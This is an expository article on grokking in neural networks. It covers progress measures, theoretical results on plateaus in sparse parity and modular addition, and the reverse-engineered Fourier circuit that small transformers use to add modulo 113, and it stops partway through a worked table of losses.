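# Progress measures and hidden phases in sudden generalisation during neural network training

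## Sudden generalisation and what a progress measure is

Grokking is generalisation that happens suddenly, long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that takes an input and gives each possible answer a score. The operations use many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the right answers to a set of examples score higher. Normally the network improves on new examples of the same kind at roughly the same time. In grokking, it gets the training examples right early, does no better than chance on new ones for thousands of steps, and then learns to answer nearly all of them correctly. The plateau is the period when accuracy on new examples barely changes.

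During the plateau, the network may develop nothing useful until just before the jump, or something may build up throughout without changing the accuracy. Researchers who suspected a hidden build-up began to look for other quantities that change gradually while accuracy stays flat. They call these quantities progress measures.

### The first report

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the effect its name in *Grokking*. Their leading example is division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 times 2 is 98, which wraps round to 1. Excluding division by zero, there are 9,312 such equations. Power and colleagues drew half of them at random as training data and kept the rest as test data, which they call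 "validation" data and which never affects the weights. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and nothing to indicate that 12 comes after 11. It has to fill in the missing half of the division table from the half it is given.

The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. That is more than enough to store 4,656 answers individually.

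Researchers track accuracy and loss during such a run, on both the training data and the test data, which gives four curves. Accuracy is the share of examples for which the network's top-scoring answer is right. Loss is the penalty that training minimises. It is small when the network gives the right answer a high probability, and very large when the network is confident and wrong.

Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance, about one in 97, until roughly step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, measures this gap by the grokking delay. This is the step at which test accuracy first passes some threshold, divided by the step at which training accuracy passes it. Here the delay is about 1,000, but changing the threshold from 95%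 to 99% can change it.

These curves can look more sudden than they are because the time axis is often logarithmic, which makes the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. Measured in steps, the climb in the division run may well have lasted longer than the plateau before it. In other runs, the change is sudden even on a linear axis. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113. Its test loss stayed flat for about 8,000 passes over the training data and then dropped within the next 4,600.

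Grokking also depends on the training settings. Power and colleagues found it typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and test curves were closer together. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects and the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. For some operations, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

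Weight decay also matters. It shrinks every weight a little at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes they tried. They left it out of their division run to show how late generalisation can come. But the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (rules that favour simpler solutions). Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained more than a thousand tiny networks to map this dependence. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. More of it produced late generalisation, still more made training and test loss fall together, and too much stopped the networks from learning anything.

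### Tools for looking behind the curves

Researchers save checkpoints, copies of the network at single moments of training, so that they can go back to the plateau once they know how the run ended. In a checkpoint they may look for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. They test a suspected circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing that part of the computation and seeing what goes wrong. A probe, which leaves the network unchanged, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers often use probes and ablations together because a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

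### How a gradual change comes to look sudden

Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, the units of text a language model writes, and counts as right only if all ten are right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.001 at p = 0.5, 0.35 at p = 0.9 and 0.90 at p = 0.99. The slope of this curve is 10p⁹, so one more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points to the whole-answer score near p = 0.5 and about nine points near p = 0.99. A plot of whole-answer scores alone will therefore look flat and then rise sharply, even though the network improved throughout.

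Zhao states the general case. Let s be a score that changes continuously during training, and suppose the benchmark value is 1 if s has reached a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The benchmark value jumps when s crosses τ, however slowly s changes. Accuracy behaves like this even when the answer is a single token, as in the division task, because only the top-scoring answer counts. In Zhao's example, a network's probability for the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while one wrong answer stays slightly ahead, so accuracy stays at zero even though the network has learned a great deal.

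Test accuracy is an average over thousands of examples, so it jumps only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same time. If they crossed at scattered times, the curve would climb gradually. We would expect them to cross together if the network used one shared computation for the whole table, but not if it learned the missing entries one at a time.

Thresholds don't explain everything in grokking either. Loss has no threshold, yet the test loss of the division run rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, while in the addition network it stayed flat and then dropped. So switching to a continuous score does not remove the jump. Pearce and colleagues give a simple example in which the loss drops sharply while the weights mostly change smoothly. They trained a network on random strings of thirty 1s and 0s to tell whether the first three digits held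 an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were irrelevant. At first the network used all thirty digits to memorise its 1,200 training strings. Weight decay then shrank the weights attached to the irrelevant digits, and the network generalised rapidly only as the last of those weights disappeared. Presumably even a little remaining noise from the irrelevant digits was enough to make the answer wrong on a new string.

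There is a similar dispute about language models, where some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Some researchers argue that these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under a metric that gives partial credit. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) presents three text-generation tasks in which the jump remained under every metric available, including several that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions whether edit distance, which counts the tokens one must change to reach the right answer, is a suitable measure of arithmetic. This doubt seems fair, because a sum with the wrong leading digit can get the same credit as one that is off by one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice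 of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and in internal representations during single training runs.

### What makes a quantity a progress measure

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the idea of a progress measure in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They argued that training on a puzzle about hidden subsets of bits makes continual progress that loss and error do not show, and they traced this progress to a property of the training signal that they call a Fourier gap. Nanda and colleagues then required a progress measure to vary more smoothly than the visible score, move earlier, and have a causal link to the jump.

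Not everyone uses all of these criteria. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes progress measures as quantities that vary more smoothly than loss or accuracy and so give an earlier signal, without mentioning causes. Barez and colleagues describe a quantity, defined on the network's internals, that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, which implicitly brings in causes. The difference matters because a measure can easily be smooth and early without explaining anything. The number of training steps completed, for example, meets both criteria perfectly.

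The total size of the weights is a more plausible example. In the addition network, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during the plateau, well before test loss moved. But weight decay should reduce that sum in any network that has fitted its training data, so the fall alone doesn't show whether the network is about to generalise. Nanda and colleagues take it as a clue that weight decay drives the change, and they may be right. Even then, weight decay could both shrink the weights and favour the general solution, so that the two curves move together without either causing the other.

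In the division run, test loss rose for most of the plateau, probably because the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers. This rise was a smooth, early signal of generalisation, but it also fits ordinary overfitting, where a network does well on its training data, does badly on everything else, and never recovers.

Hindsight makes this worse because a researcher with a finished run already knows when the jump came. If they record enough quantities, some will change trend before the jump by chance.

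The measures that Nanda and colleagues propose, restricted and excluded loss, have a better claim than most to being progress measures, because they come from ablating the computation that the finished network performs. But this does not show that they meet the causal condition. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating a circuit in the final network shows only that the ability depends on the circuit at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to appear. Showing that would require interfering with the circuit while it is forming and checking whether the jump happens at a different time or not at all.

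A progress measure that changes before the jump may still not give advance warning. Researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then compute it on checkpoints saved earlier in training, so they see the early change only after the jump. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures do not let them predict when the jump will happen, and Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence that a network's internals can give early warning is retrospective in this way.

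### Phases and phase transitions

Nanda and colleagues use their measures to divide training into three phases: memorisation, the formation of a circuit, and a clean-up of what the network had memorised. A phase is an interval of training in which one kind of change dominates; some authors call it a "stage". Phases need not have sharp borders and can overlap.

In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes sharper as the system grows. A cluster of a few hundred molecules melts over a range of temperatures, while a block of ice melts at a single temperature. The machine-learning literature uses the term far more loosely. Barak and colleagues apply it to training curves with a long flat stretch followed by a rapid fall. Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous.

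Zhao argues that a steep curve is not enough to call a change a phase transition. One also needs an order parameter, a quantity that is near zero in one regime and near one in the other. It should track the mechanism and be distinct from the test accuracy it is supposed to explain. Then one has to vary the network's width, the amount of data or the computing power and check that the change sharpens as that quantity grows. A single run on a table of 9,312 equations covers only one size, so it cannot show whether the change would sharpen in a larger system, however abrupt its curve looks.

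## What theory proves about progress during a plateau

For a few simplified networks, researchers have proved that training makes steady progress while accuracy stays flat. The proofs cover two kinds of plateau. In grokking, the plateau comes after the network has fitted its training data. Other networks plateau before they fit anything, and do no better than chance on both training and test examples until accuracy suddenly rises. The two plateaus look alike on a plot of test accuracy, so it is easy to confuse results about them.

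### The sparse parity puzzle

Barak and colleagues study the earlier plateau using a puzzle called sparse parity. In a small example, each input is a string of ten bits, each either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits at three secret positions, say 2, 5 and 9. The label is therefore +1 if an even number of those three bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The network is trained on labelled strings and has to predict the labels of new ones. In general, there are n bits, and k of them determine the label.

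The puzzle gives no partial credit. Positions 2, 5 and 8 are two-thirds right, but the product of those three bits matches the label on exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess with every position wrong. A learner who can only check the accuracy of a guess has to try the 120 possible triples until one works. Random search is therefore the natural rival to hidden progress as an explanation for a long plateau that ends suddenly. The weights may change at random until they reach the right triple, in which case there would be no hidden progress to find. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps to predict the time left until success, and a random search with no memory has no such measure.

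Their experiments are evidence against the idea that the network learns by random search. A random search is more likely to first succeed on its first guess than on any other, yet they saw no successes near the start in a million training runs. Random search should also be faster in a wider network, because more units are tried in parallel. But when they widened their networks to as many as three million hidden units, training time stopped falling beyond a certain width. Training time also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which random examples the network saw.

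### What the first gradient contains

Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Barak and colleagues begin with a single unit that adds up all n bits, each with weight 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. One such unit cannot compute a parity, but its gradient already differs between the hidden positions and the rest.

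For a simple loss (minus the label times the output), the size of the gradient at position i comes from averaging a product over all strings: the label, times bit i, times a factor that is 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If position i is hidden, bit i appears twice and cancels because its square is always 1, which leaves the other k − 1 hidden bits in the product. If position i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and the product contains k + 1 bits.

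The remaining factor, whether the total is at least zero, is a majority vote among the bits. So the gradient at a hidden position measures how strongly the majority vote correlates with the product of the other k − 1 hidden bits, while the gradient at any other position measures its correlation with the product of all k hidden bits and the bit at that position. When these correlations are not zero, the shorter product has the larger one. The difference is called the Fourier gap because the correlations are the Fourier coefficients of the majority function. A function has a Fourier gap of γ if its correlation with every product of k − 1 hidden bits is larger, in absolute value, by at least γ than its correlation with any product of all k hidden bits and one more.

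For example, when two of eleven bits are hidden, the product at a hidden position is the other hidden bit, which agrees with the majority in about 62% of strings. At any other position, it is a product of three bits, which agrees with the majority in about 49%. The gradient grows with the distance from 50%, where there is no correlation, so it is nine times as large at the hidden positions as at the others.

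The gap γ shrinks as the number of hidden bits k grows, roughly as n to the power −(k − 1)/2. Detecting a difference of γ in a noisy average takes about 1/γ² examples, which here means about n to the power k − 1. Each additional hidden bit therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about n.

This gap disappears when there are three hidden bits and an odd number of bits in total. Flipping every bit reverses the majority vote but leaves a product of two or four bits unchanged, so the vote has zero correlation with either product. The network then needs biases, constants that its units add to their totals, to break the symmetry.

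### How small updates add up

In ordinary training, each update uses a small batch of random examples, so the gradient is mostly noise. The weight at each position takes a random walk with a slight drift, and the drift is stronger at the hidden positions. After t updates, a drift of β per update has moved the weight by βt, while noise of size σ per update has moved it by about σ√t. If β is 0.01 and σ is 1, the noise has the larger effect for the first 10,000 updates. After a million, the drift has moved the weight about ten times as far as the noise has.

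Barak and colleagues derive a simple progress measure from this argument, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau, and the loss began to fall only once the weights at the hidden positions had become larger than all the others. The argument assumes that the gradient stays near its initial value. In their experiments with a single sine-wave unit, the Fourier gap grew during training, and their theory does not explain why.

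The proof that progress accumulates over many updates covers only an idealised network. This network divides the string into k blocks with exactly one hidden bit in each, takes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the sums. On average, the gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. The weight on each block's hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the corresponding weights in the other blocks, so growth in one block speeds up growth in the rest. With three blocks and all weights starting at 1, each of these weights v follows dv/dt = v², which gives v = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and goes to infinity at t = 1.

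Accuracy lags far behind because the network multiplies three unreliable signs. If each block's sum has the same sign as its hidden bit with probability q, the network is right with probability ½ + ½(2q − 1)³, which is 50.4% at q = 0.6 and 86% at q = 0.95. If each block has 10,001 bits, the 10,000 irrelevant ones contribute noise of typical size 100, while the hidden weight starts at 1. Halfway through training, every hidden weight has doubled, but accuracy is above 50% by only about two parts in a million. It reaches 51% at about t = 0.97 and 100% at t = 1.

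The general theorem is that, with three or more blocks, the share of training time spent below 51% accuracy approaches 100% as the blocks grow. It assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The rise in accuracy therefore becomes sharper as the blocks grow, like a phase transition in physics. A second theorem covers training on random examples in batches of any size. It guarantees success within roughly (n/k)^(2k − 1) steps if the step sizes follow a specially chosen schedule.

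### The theorem for ordinary networks

Barak and colleagues also prove a theorem for a standard network with one hidden layer. It requires an even number k of hidden bits, an odd total number n of bits, starting weights of +1 or −1, and a batch of about n to the power k examples. The three-in-ten puzzle meets neither of the first two conditions. The hidden layer trains for only one step, in which weight decay removes the starting weights and leaves only the gradient. After that, only the output layer changes. The theorem therefore shows that the first gradient on a batch this large is enough to identify the hidden positions, but not that small-batch training finds them gradually.

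The evidence that many kinds of network can learn parities is experimental. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds to compute the parity of two to four hidden bits in strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, using batches of 1 to 1,024 examples and several loss functions and initialisation distributions. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. Some networks learned the parity even when 49% of the training labels were wrong, which makes it implausible that they were using exact algebra.

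Hidden progress can also occur without a plateau. In very wide networks whose units raise the sum of their inputs to the k-th power, the error fell steadily from the start.

In all these proofs and nearly all the experiments, the network is trained on fresh strings at every step. There is no fixed training set to memorise, so the plateau comes before the network fits the data. When Barak and colleagues restricted a network to a small fixed training set and added weight decay, it overfitted first and generalised much later, as in grokking. They observed this but did not prove it.

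Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, cite several later analyses of the plateau before fitting, by Abbe and colleagues, Kunin and colleagues, and Gopalani and Hu. They also describe a proof by Kumar for networks that learn to imitate another network. It shows that before the loss falls, the features, meaning the quantities the network computes from its input, have already improved enough that a new output layer fitted to them would make smaller errors.

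### Why fitting can come without generalisation

A theory of the plateau in grokking has to explain both why the network's first solution fails on new examples and why training later moves away from it.

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) study modular addition in a network with one hidden layer whose units square their summed inputs. Early in training, the network's weights move so little that its features are effectively fixed. It then behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs, using a similarity measure chosen before seeing any data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a wide enough network can fit its training data perfectly in this way.

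They also prove that it cannot generalise in this way unless it is trained on a large part of the table. As in the division task, the numbers are arbitrary symbols, so at the start the true addition table is no easier for it to learn than any table made by shuffling the symbols. Its fixed features would have to suit all these tables equally well, and there are too many tables for that. In the simplest version of the result, the network must decide whether c is the correct sum of a and b, which gives p³ possible triples for addition modulo p. If the training set contains less than a fixed fraction of these triples, the expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

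Networks with small weights can generalise from much less data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that slightly more than p² triples are enough if the network fits them and its largest weight is close to the minimum needed to do so. That is roughly 1/p of all triples, a share that shrinks as p grows. When the network has to output the sum instead, about p^(5/3) of the p² pairs are enough.

These theorems describe the two ends of the grokking plateau. Mohamadi and colleagues rely on experiments for what happens in between. In these experiments, the network's measure of similarity hardly changed before the training data were fitted and changed drastically afterwards. Starting from smaller weights shortened the delay, and small enough weights eliminated it. These results support their account of the plateau, but Mohamadi and colleagues do not prove that any quantity improves steadily during it.

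### The slow drift under weight decay

That steady change could be a drift caused by weight decay. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, summarise a theory by Boursier and colleagues in which the network first fits its training data quickly. A small weight decay then moves it slowly through a connected set of solutions where the training loss has zero gradient, reducing the sum of the squared weights.

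A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can delay generalisation. Suppose it has one training example, for which the prediction u + v should be 2, and one test example, for which the prediction u should be 1. The weights u = 5 and v = −3 fit the training example perfectly but give the wrong answer on the test example. Weight decay of strength λ keeps the sum very close to 2 but shrinks the difference between the weights exponentially, so u is very nearly 1 + 4e^(−λt). The test error therefore falls from the beginning, but if an answer counts as correct only when it is within 0.1 of the target, the test score doesn't change until about t = 3.7/λ. Halving the weight decay doubles this time.

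This is a small case of ridge regression, which fits a linear formula while penalising large squared weights. With more weights than examples, many formulas fit, and the penalty slowly selects among them. Lin and Wang cite work by Xu and colleagues that connects delayed generalisation to this selection in ridge regression. The features in such a model never change, so a network doesn't always have to learn new features to generalise late. According to a theorem by Mohamadi and colleagues, it does have to learn them for modular addition with limited data.

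The drift also has a rough timescale. According to Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, Lyu and colleagues found that a network with starting weights of scale α and a small weight decay λ stops behaving like a kernel method after a time of order (log α)/λ. The logarithm makes sense because weights that shrink as e^(−λt) take about that long to fall from α to 1.

The total size of the weights does not always track this progress. In the two-weight model, the sum of squares falls from 34 to 2. But when Lin and Wang trained networks to tell whether two numbers have the same parity, the total size stayed within about 4% of its value at fitting throughout the plateau, over 30 runs. Brief changes to weight decay late in the plateau still shifted the time of generalisation in a consistent direction. Perhaps weight decay was changing which weights were large without much affecting their total size.

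### Proofs of gradual change after fitting

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that after a network has fitted its training data, its features can change and its test accuracy can recover while its training loss stays almost constant. Their task is modular addition, and their loss is cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A network can rank every right answer first by a tiny margin and still have a loss close to that of a uniform guess. The loss of a network that gets every training answer right can therefore settle at almost any level below that of a uniform guess.

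The Fourier fraction measures how much of the variation in the hidden layer's activations depends only on the sum of the two inputs. The first theorem uses a specially chosen training set of just under half the addition table. Training accuracy stays perfect and the loss varies by less than 0.5%, while test accuracy goes from zero to 100% and the Fourier fraction rises by almost ten percentage points.

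The proof starts from a constructed network in which one group of units already adds correctly. A second group is active only on test inputs, where it initially pushes the network towards wrong answers, and a third has no effect on the answers. Weight decay shrinks the second and third groups until the first determines the result. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how the first group forms.

In the second theorem, the training set is a random four-fifths of the table instead of a special one, and the loss can stay near any positive level, however low. The Fourier fraction rises at every update but remains tiny, at most of order 1/p. After the first update, a new output layer fitted to the hidden activations would give correct answers for nearly all test pairs, whereas the network's own output layer does so only at the end. As in the first theorem, the useful information is present from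 the start, because the initial hidden layer can already express every possible table. Neither theorem proves that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches such a state, although Kumar and Sankaranarayanan observe similar behaviour from random starts in experiments.

### What the proofs leave out

Nearly all of these proofs concern networks with one hidden layer or simpler models, and some require very wide networks. For addition modulo 101, the first theorem of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan requires more than 500,000 hidden units, a thousand times as many as they use in their experiments with one hidden layer.

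Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, attempt a theory of a one-layer transformer after it has fitted its training data. They argue that weight decay evens out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the network's input symbols, and propose the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers as a progress measure. Their theorem about this distance is weak because, as stated, it only places the distance below some positive number when the weights are small, which is true of any embeddings of limited size.

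The training rules are also unusual. Barak and colleagues use plain gradient descent, and in their theorem for ordinary networks the hidden layer is frozen after one step. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan use steps whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient, so the weights keep moving even when the gradient is very small. Lin and Wang's main experiments use AdamW, which adapts its steps to past gradients and applies weight decay separately. Mohamadi and colleagues come closest to covering AdamW, because they chose their condition on the largest weight to match an earlier result about where AdamW can end up, but that condition concerns only the end of training.

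None of the proofs gives the step at which an ordinary run will generalise. The bounds for sparse parity and the timescale (log α)/λ describe how the wait changes with problem size or weight decay strength, up to unknown constants. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's second theorem gives the exact time of the jump, but only because they choose that time in advance and build the starting weights to produce it.

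## Reverse-engineering a network that adds numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues studied what forms inside an ordinary transformer during the plateau, which proofs about simplified networks don't show. They first worked out how their finished addition network, a small transformer, computes its answers, and then measured how much of that computation was already present at earlier checkpoints.

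The addition table modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The network trained on 30% of them, or 3,830, and the other 8,939 served as test data. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding represents each symbol as a list of 128 numbers. A single attention layer with four parts, called heads, brings information about a and b to the position of the equals sign. There the information passes through 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

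Nanda and colleagues trained the network for 40,000 epochs using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Each update used the entire training set, so an epoch (one pass over the training data) was a single update. The network memorised the training data quickly. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, re-analysed the run's public checkpoints and found that the training loss had fallen below 0.001 by epoch 476. Test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

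### Adding by rotation

The trained network adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. It places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of a full turn round the circle. Adding 113 moves it exactly k full turns, back to where it started, so the network needs no extra step to wrap round at 113.

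To add a and b, the network has to find the point at the angle w(a + b). It has the coordinates of the two separate points, which are the cosine and sine of wa and of wb. Two trigonometric identities combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network must then turn this point into a score for every candidate answer c. A third identity gives the cosine of the angle between the sum and the candidate:

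cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the last step is only a weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work by hand. For example, 3 + 5 is 8, which wraps round to 1. At frequency 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, further round the circle than the one before. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. By the angle-addition identities, the cosine of the summed angle is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and its sine is (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°, where the number 1 is.

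The same calculation at frequencies 2 and 3 gives every candidate two more scores, which the network can add to the first:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The right answer leads the runners-up by 0.38 with frequency 1 alone, 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with all three. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, so a wrong answer close to the right one at one frequency is usually further away at another.

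In addition modulo 113, any single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones, which are 1/113 of a turn away and score only 0.0015 lower. At frequency 14, these are the answers that are 8 too high or too low. At frequency 35, the same answers are almost opposite the right one and score −0.99. Answers that are off by 16 score above 0.96 at both frequencies, but they score below zero at frequency 52. When the network's five frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer's total score is about 2.4 higher than that of any other answer.

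The network converts its scores to probabilities using exponentials, so a lead of 5 makes the right answer about 150 times as probable as its rival. To get that lead from one frequency, the network would have to multiply its scores by more than 3,000, but with the five it only has to double them. Larger scores require larger weights, so weight decay presumably favours using several frequencies.

### How the network multiplies

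The first two identities require multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, but neurons only compute weighted sums and cut off negative results. Attention is one way to multiply. Each head divides its attention between a and b, and Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a is very nearly one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The head multiplies this share by the information it brings from a, which is also made of waves, so the result contains products of waves. Two of the four heads do this, each for one frequency. The other two have opposite attention patterns that cancel, so together they only make the waves from the embedding larger.

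Neurons can also compute products. Squaring a sum gives (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², which contains the product uv. A neuron that sets negative totals to zero does something similar. Its output is half the total plus half the total's absolute value, and the absolute value, like the square, is the same for x and −x. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this symmetry is what matters in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no attention, to add modulo 23, and then replaced the neurons' zeroing step with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power. It fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with x and x³, which change sign when x does.

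A squaring neuron also outputs waves unrelated to the sum. In the network of He and colleagues, each neuron uses a single frequency, but the waves start at different points on the circle for different neurons. When these starting points are evenly spread, the unwanted waves largely cancel, leaving the wave for the sum. He and colleagues prove that even in the ideal case, the wrong candidates 2a and 2b are boosted half as much as a + b, which is still little enough for a + b to score highest.

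Networks may not all combine the waves in the same way. According to Fuentes and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks with different settings and starting weights can learn another algorithm, which Zhong's team named the Pizza, instead of the Clock of Nanda and colleagues. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in 2026 that both types of network learn equivalent representations and use the same underlying algorithm.

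### Evidence that the network uses this algorithm

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform finds the size of each wave. If the network adds by rotation, a few of the waves in its weights should be large and the rest close to zero. There is no obvious reason why a network that stored 3,830 separate answers would show this pattern.

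Nanda and colleagues found periodic patterns throughout the network. Only six of the 56 frequencies have substantial size in the embedding, and the later layers make significant use of five of them, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention and neuron activity also rise and fall regularly as a and b increase. The output scores depend on both a and b, so describing them in full takes 12,769 products of waves, but only 20 are significant, four for each key frequency.

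Regular patterns alone don't show that the network carries out the identities, so Nanda and colleagues examined the weights that connect the neurons to the scores. These weights form a table of 113 answers by 512 neurons. Describing such a table could take as many as 113 independent patterns, but the ten cosine and sine waves of the five key frequencies describe this one with a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. If the network uses the algorithm, the combinations of neurons feeding these ten patterns should compute cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and those two functions account for 93 to 98% of the variation in the combinations. The weighted sum of five cosines that the algorithm predicts accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

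Most individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of waves at a single frequency and their products explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Nanda and colleagues grouped these neurons by frequency and found that each group affects the scores almost entirely through waves at its own frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute little besides a cosine and a sine wave at that frequency.

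They then tested the account by ablation. The unaltered network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing the 433 neurons' outputs with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised it greatly, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

The improvement itself matters little, since a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means a probability of more than 0.9999997 for the right answer. The more important result is that the network performs no worse without the rest of its scores. In the opposite ablation, Nanda and colleagues removed the ten patterns from the neurons' outputs, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. The key frequencies are therefore both necessary and sufficient for the finished network's performance.

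This doesn't mean that the neurons multiply waves exactly. Fuentes and colleagues varied the input continuously, rather than using only the 113 symbols, and examined the neurons' contribution at each key frequency. Exact multiplication would turn a tiny circle of inputs into another circle. The network typically stretched it into an ellipse about twice as long as wide. It also produced a mirror image at between 1% and 21% of the sampled points, depending on the frequency. The algorithm describes how the network gets the right answers for its actual inputs, but the network can behave quite differently between them.

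Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points, and each network used a different set of three or four key frequencies. They also tried two-layer transformers, smaller moduli and larger training sets. Every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm. This includes networks trained on 60 to 90% of the table, which generalised with no delay, so a network can learn the algorithm without grokking.

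### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned two of these ablations into progress measures by applying them to every checkpoint. Restricted loss estimates how well a checkpoint would do with the circuit alone. They use the Fourier transform to break the checkpoint's scores for all 12,769 pairs into products of waves. They then set everything to zero except the constant and the 20 products that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies, reconstruct the scores, and compute the loss. A low restricted loss means the checkpoint already contains a working circuit, even if something else is making its answers worse.

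Excluded loss estimates how well the checkpoint would do without the circuit. To compute it, they remove only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs. What the network has memorised should be spread thinly over all the products of waves, so removing a few should hardly affect it. Excluded loss therefore stays close to the ordinary training loss while the network relies on memory, and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

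This only works on training pairs, because the network can memorise only those. A memorising network fails on new pairs whether or not the key frequencies are there, so a high loss on new pairs would not show which method the network was using.

A simplified example shows how the losses separate. Suppose that on every training pair, the right answer leads all the others by 20, and that this lead is the sum of a memorised part and a part from the circuit. On a new pair, the circuit contributes the same amount as before, but the memorised part raises the score of one wrong answer. As the circuit takes over, the losses change as follows:

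| Memorised part | Circuit part | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 | 4.7 | 20 |
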